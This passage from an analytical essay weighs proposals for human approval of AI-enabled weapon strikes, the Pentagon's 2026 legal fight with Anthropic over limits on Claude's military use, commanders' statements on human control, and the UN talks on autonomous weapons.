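The proposal also contradicts itself. It describes the choice between automatic and manual control as meaningless when an operator has ten seconds or less, but it sets the minimum at five seconds. The group calls this a deliberately low floor and says operators also need training and better displays. That is fair, but by the proposal's own reasoning, a commander could obey the rule and still have no real control.

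Its best-known example doesn't fit well either. The group says the Patriot operator who shot down the RAF Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about 60 seconds, twelve times the proposed minimum. The crew did lack a working identification system and contact with headquarters. A Patriot defending against missiles would probably be exempt anyway.

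Five seconds would allow reviewers to work extremely fast:

- one reviewer: 60 ÷ 5 = 12 targets a minute, or 720 an hour
- reviewers needed for 1,000 targets in 20 minutes: 50 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 4.2, so five people

Earlier, the same attack needed 250 reviewers at five minutes per target. A contractor could meet the new rule with a button that stays grey for five seconds, and a tired operator could spend those seconds waiting for it to turn green. It is also unclear whether the weapon would need approval or would fire after five seconds unless someone stopped it. The group says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which suggests the weapon would need approval.

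Still, the delay would do little harm. Two jets closing at 600 metres per second would be 3 km nearer after five seconds, which matters in a dogfight but not much at a range of 100 km. A pause can also help when nobody has time to think. During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed. The comparison is imperfect, because no exchange can impose a pause on two warring states.

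The requirement to justify each waiver may be more useful than the five seconds, because Congress would learn how often commanders wanted to do without a person. The group's other proposal seems better. It would have suppliers state, before they win a contract, what data their software learned from, how it fails and where the military should not use it. The group says that the Pentagon's Maven system had learned mainly from pictures of the Middle East and needed new ones before it was useful in Ukraine. A warning about that limitation would help an operator more than a timer would.

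### Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association. The military was already using Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, but Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

- **27 February:** The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, and Hegseth directed it to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's rival OpenAI then accepted the "any lawful use" terms, according to Human Rights Watch.
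- **March:** Anthropic sued, calling the label illegal retaliation. SecurityWeek reports that the label ended a $200 million contract and barred other government contractors from working with the company.
- **April:** A federal court refused to lift the label, according to a New York Times report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites in a letter to the Pentagon.
- **August:** A federal court in California found that a parallel label, issued under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
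- **25 September:** A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood. The majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The courts reached different results on two labels, each issued under a different law. Neither ruling settles whether a machine should choose whom to attack.

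The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. A commander can't rely on a tool if its supplier might object halfway through a war. Anthropic can reply that a manufacturer may refuse to sell for uses it considers unsafe, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, which it did. Neither argument explains why the government needed a label designed to stop foreign sabotage when it could have ended the contract.

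The "any lawful use" standard does not require a person to approve each strike, because neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 does. Warren objects that the standard could allow civilian harm. Human Rights Watch says a January Pentagon memo apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Leaving that phrase out of a memo would not by itself have changed the directive, which still contained the requirement when Trump ordered its revision in June.

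### Hegseth and Bradley

On 19 May 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, told a conference in Tampa that the military needed a "reality check" about AI on the battlefield. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) quotes his promise that there will "always be a human in the loop" when his forces use violence. "Machines can't be held accountable," he added. SecurityWeek contrasted his caution with the push for speed from Hegseth, who had said in January that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

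They disagree less than this suggests. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, KTVZ reports. Trump had told Time magazine much the same, according to Good Morning America (2026). Bradley does not oppose the technology. A month before his speech, he told lawmakers that special operations forces were adding AI and autonomy "at every level", according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026).

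Bradley's "human in the loop" may also require less human control than the phrase suggests. SecurityWeek reports that he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, as long as people are confident it will direct violence only where they intend. He compared this to slinging a stone, where the thrower must trust that it will hit what he aimed at. The thrower can't call the stone back, so the comparison supports Horowitz's standard of human judgment better than it supports human approval of every strike.

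Hegseth and Bradley seem to differ mainly on pace. Bradley said that his command would not relax its tests for new AI tools, while Hegseth wants the whole department to adopt AI at "wartime speed". In an interview with Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, drew a clearer distinction between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. By that distinction, Hegseth and Bradley both say they want AI that supports the process.

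### The UN decision

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished a text that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting those negotiations in November.

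They did not get their way. After a week of talks, the members agreed on 21 November to develop rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. According to The Science Diplomat, the US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

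The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that, according to the Swiss chairman, the members had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a "softened agreement" to extend discussions. Both accounts can be right, because the members promised to "elaborate" a possible accord, which could mean either a treaty or a statement of good intentions.

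Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a treaty in 2028 as well. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) therefore calls for taking the issue elsewhere. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and states negotiated bans outside the convention in 1997 and 2008, though the US, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict because its opponents would stay away, but it would not bind the countries that make many of the weapons. It might still affect the US if allies that had joined refused to let American forces use such weapons from their bases.

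### Facts, values and wording

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does software identify targets better than crews do? | Fact | Error rates for both on the same cases |
| Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes? | Fact | Planted false targets, as in airport screening |
| Would waiting for approval lose a war with China? | Fact, but hard to test | Exercises with heavy jamming |
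| Should a person decide even if machines make fewer mistakes? | Value | No experiment |
| May a supplier limit how the military uses its AI? | Value and law | Courts or Congress |
| Does Bradley disagree with Hegseth about human control? | Mostly wording | A statement of which steps need a person |
| Should the UN rules be binding? | Value and national interest | A vote could count opinions, but the talks need consensus |

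Unclear terms make this debate harder. In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre defined "meaningful human control", a phrase that the US government rejects. Their definition required a trained operator to make an informed decision, know enough to act lawfully, and use a tested weapon. An ordinary homing missile can meet that definition, but many campaigners want something much stricter. The Pentagon's terms can be vague too. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "discrete group of potential targets", and Just Security notes that it is unclear how the department interprets this. The phrase would surely cover five tanks in a column but might not cover fifty spread across a valley.

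Better definitions would not end the argument about dignity. If tests showed that a machine wrongly killed half as many civilians as crews did, Arkin would have a reason to use it, but Heyns's objection about dignity would be just as strong.

That test result does not exist, so for now the factual and moral arguments mostly support the same conclusion. A person should approve every attack where civilians live among fighters, because targets there are rare, software is at its worst and crews usually have time. A ship facing thirty missiles is the opposite case, because it could be sunk while waiting for a person to approve each shot. Drone wingmen hunting bombers over a war zone fall in between. Whether they should fire without approval depends largely on how often their software would mistake an airliner for a bomber, and the Air Force has not published a figure.
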